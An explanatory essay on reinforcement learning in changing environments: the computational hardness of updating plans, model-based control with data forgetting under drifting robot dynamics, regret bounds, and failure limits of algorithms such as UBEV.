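An agent that knows exactly what has changed still has to update its plan. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) consider the smallest possible change, which moves probability from one next state to another for a single state and action. They prove that, in the worst case, keeping even an approximate value of the best policy up to date takes an average of nearly SAH operations per change, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With 10,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is about 10 million operations.

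The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, under which no method can do substantially better than trying every setting of the variables as the clauses of a satisfiability puzzle get longer. Adding a new action is much easier than changing an existing one, because the time needed for an addition grows only polynomially with H and the required precision.

Papadimitriou and Peng therefore suggest that restarting may be better than updating. But their theorem is about computing time, so it is a reason to solve the model again from scratch, but not to discard data that are still valid.

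### Robots that wear out

In continuous control, old data can make the model's predictions wrong while its estimated uncertainty stays small. Suppose a push moves a cart 2 metres in 500 trials, then the motor weakens and the same push moves it 1 metre in the next 500. A Gaussian process fitted to all the data predicts 1.5 metres. With a noise variance of 0.1, its posterior standard deviation σ is about 0.01 metres, so the error of 0.5 metres is about 50 times σ. The error can be this large because σ depends on where the agent collected data, but not on when it was collected or whether the results agree.

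*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds forgetting to SOMBRL, which rewards the agent for uncertainty. One version empties the data buffer every m episodes, and the other keeps only the last m episodes. The model's error is at most βσ plus a term for the drift since the oldest episode in the buffer. The paper's bound on the possible loss from drift is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy looks best, and the agent can leave it out of the uncertainty bonus.

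Over K episodes, the regret is of order

$$K\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^3}{m}}+\gamma\,m^{3/2}\,V$$

up to logarithms and factors for the episode length. Here γ is the maximum information gain from m episodes, and V is the total change in the dynamics, measured by the kernel's norm. More data reduce the first term but increase the second. For 10,000 episodes and m = 100, the bound is about 1,000(1 + V), ignoring γ. With the best choice of m that doesn't depend on V, regret is sublinear only if V grows more slowly than about K^(1/4).

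If the agent keeps all its data, any lasting drift makes this bound useless. An upper bound can't prove that forgetting is necessary, but the experiments give more direct evidence. When the available torque on a simulated pendulum fell by half, the regret of ordinary SOMBRL grew linearly, while both forgetting versions recovered.

Iten and colleagues also tested the methods on a real remote-controlled car that had to park while its maximum throttle fell from episode 14 onwards. After 30 episodes, the version with resets could park, but ordinary SOMBRL could not. In the neural-network versions, they also periodically moved the weights partway towards random values, so these tests combine two kinds of forgetting.

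The paper describes its dynamic regret guarantee as the first for continuous spaces and nonlinear dynamics, but *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020) had already proved one for continuous MDPs with a different kind of kernel method.

### Failures that keep coming

In a changing environment, a uniform-PAC limit on bad episodes can at best apply separately to each period between changes. If the limit is 10,000 and the environment changes every 100,000 episodes, up to a tenth of all episodes may be bad, however long the agent runs. *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards* (Gajane, Ortner and Auer, 2018) bounds the number of suboptimal steps for an agent that uses a sliding window.

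Some of these failures are unavoidable. With six states, two actions, ten steps and a change every 100,000 episodes, the lower bound for abrupt changes gives an average loss of about 0.35 per episode, ignoring constants. No episode can lose more than 10, so at least 2.5% of episodes must have a gap above 0.1. Running the agent longer does not lower this minimum. Slow drift may instead spread the loss over many small errors.

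An algorithm whose total number of mistakes levels off in a fixed environment can do especially badly after a change. UBEV's error bars do not widen with time, so it eventually stops trying the routes it has rejected. If one of them later becomes the best while the route in use stays as it was, UBEV does not detect the change and takes a worse route in every later episode. To detect such a change, an agent has to keep testing routes that look worse, and most of those tests will lose reward.
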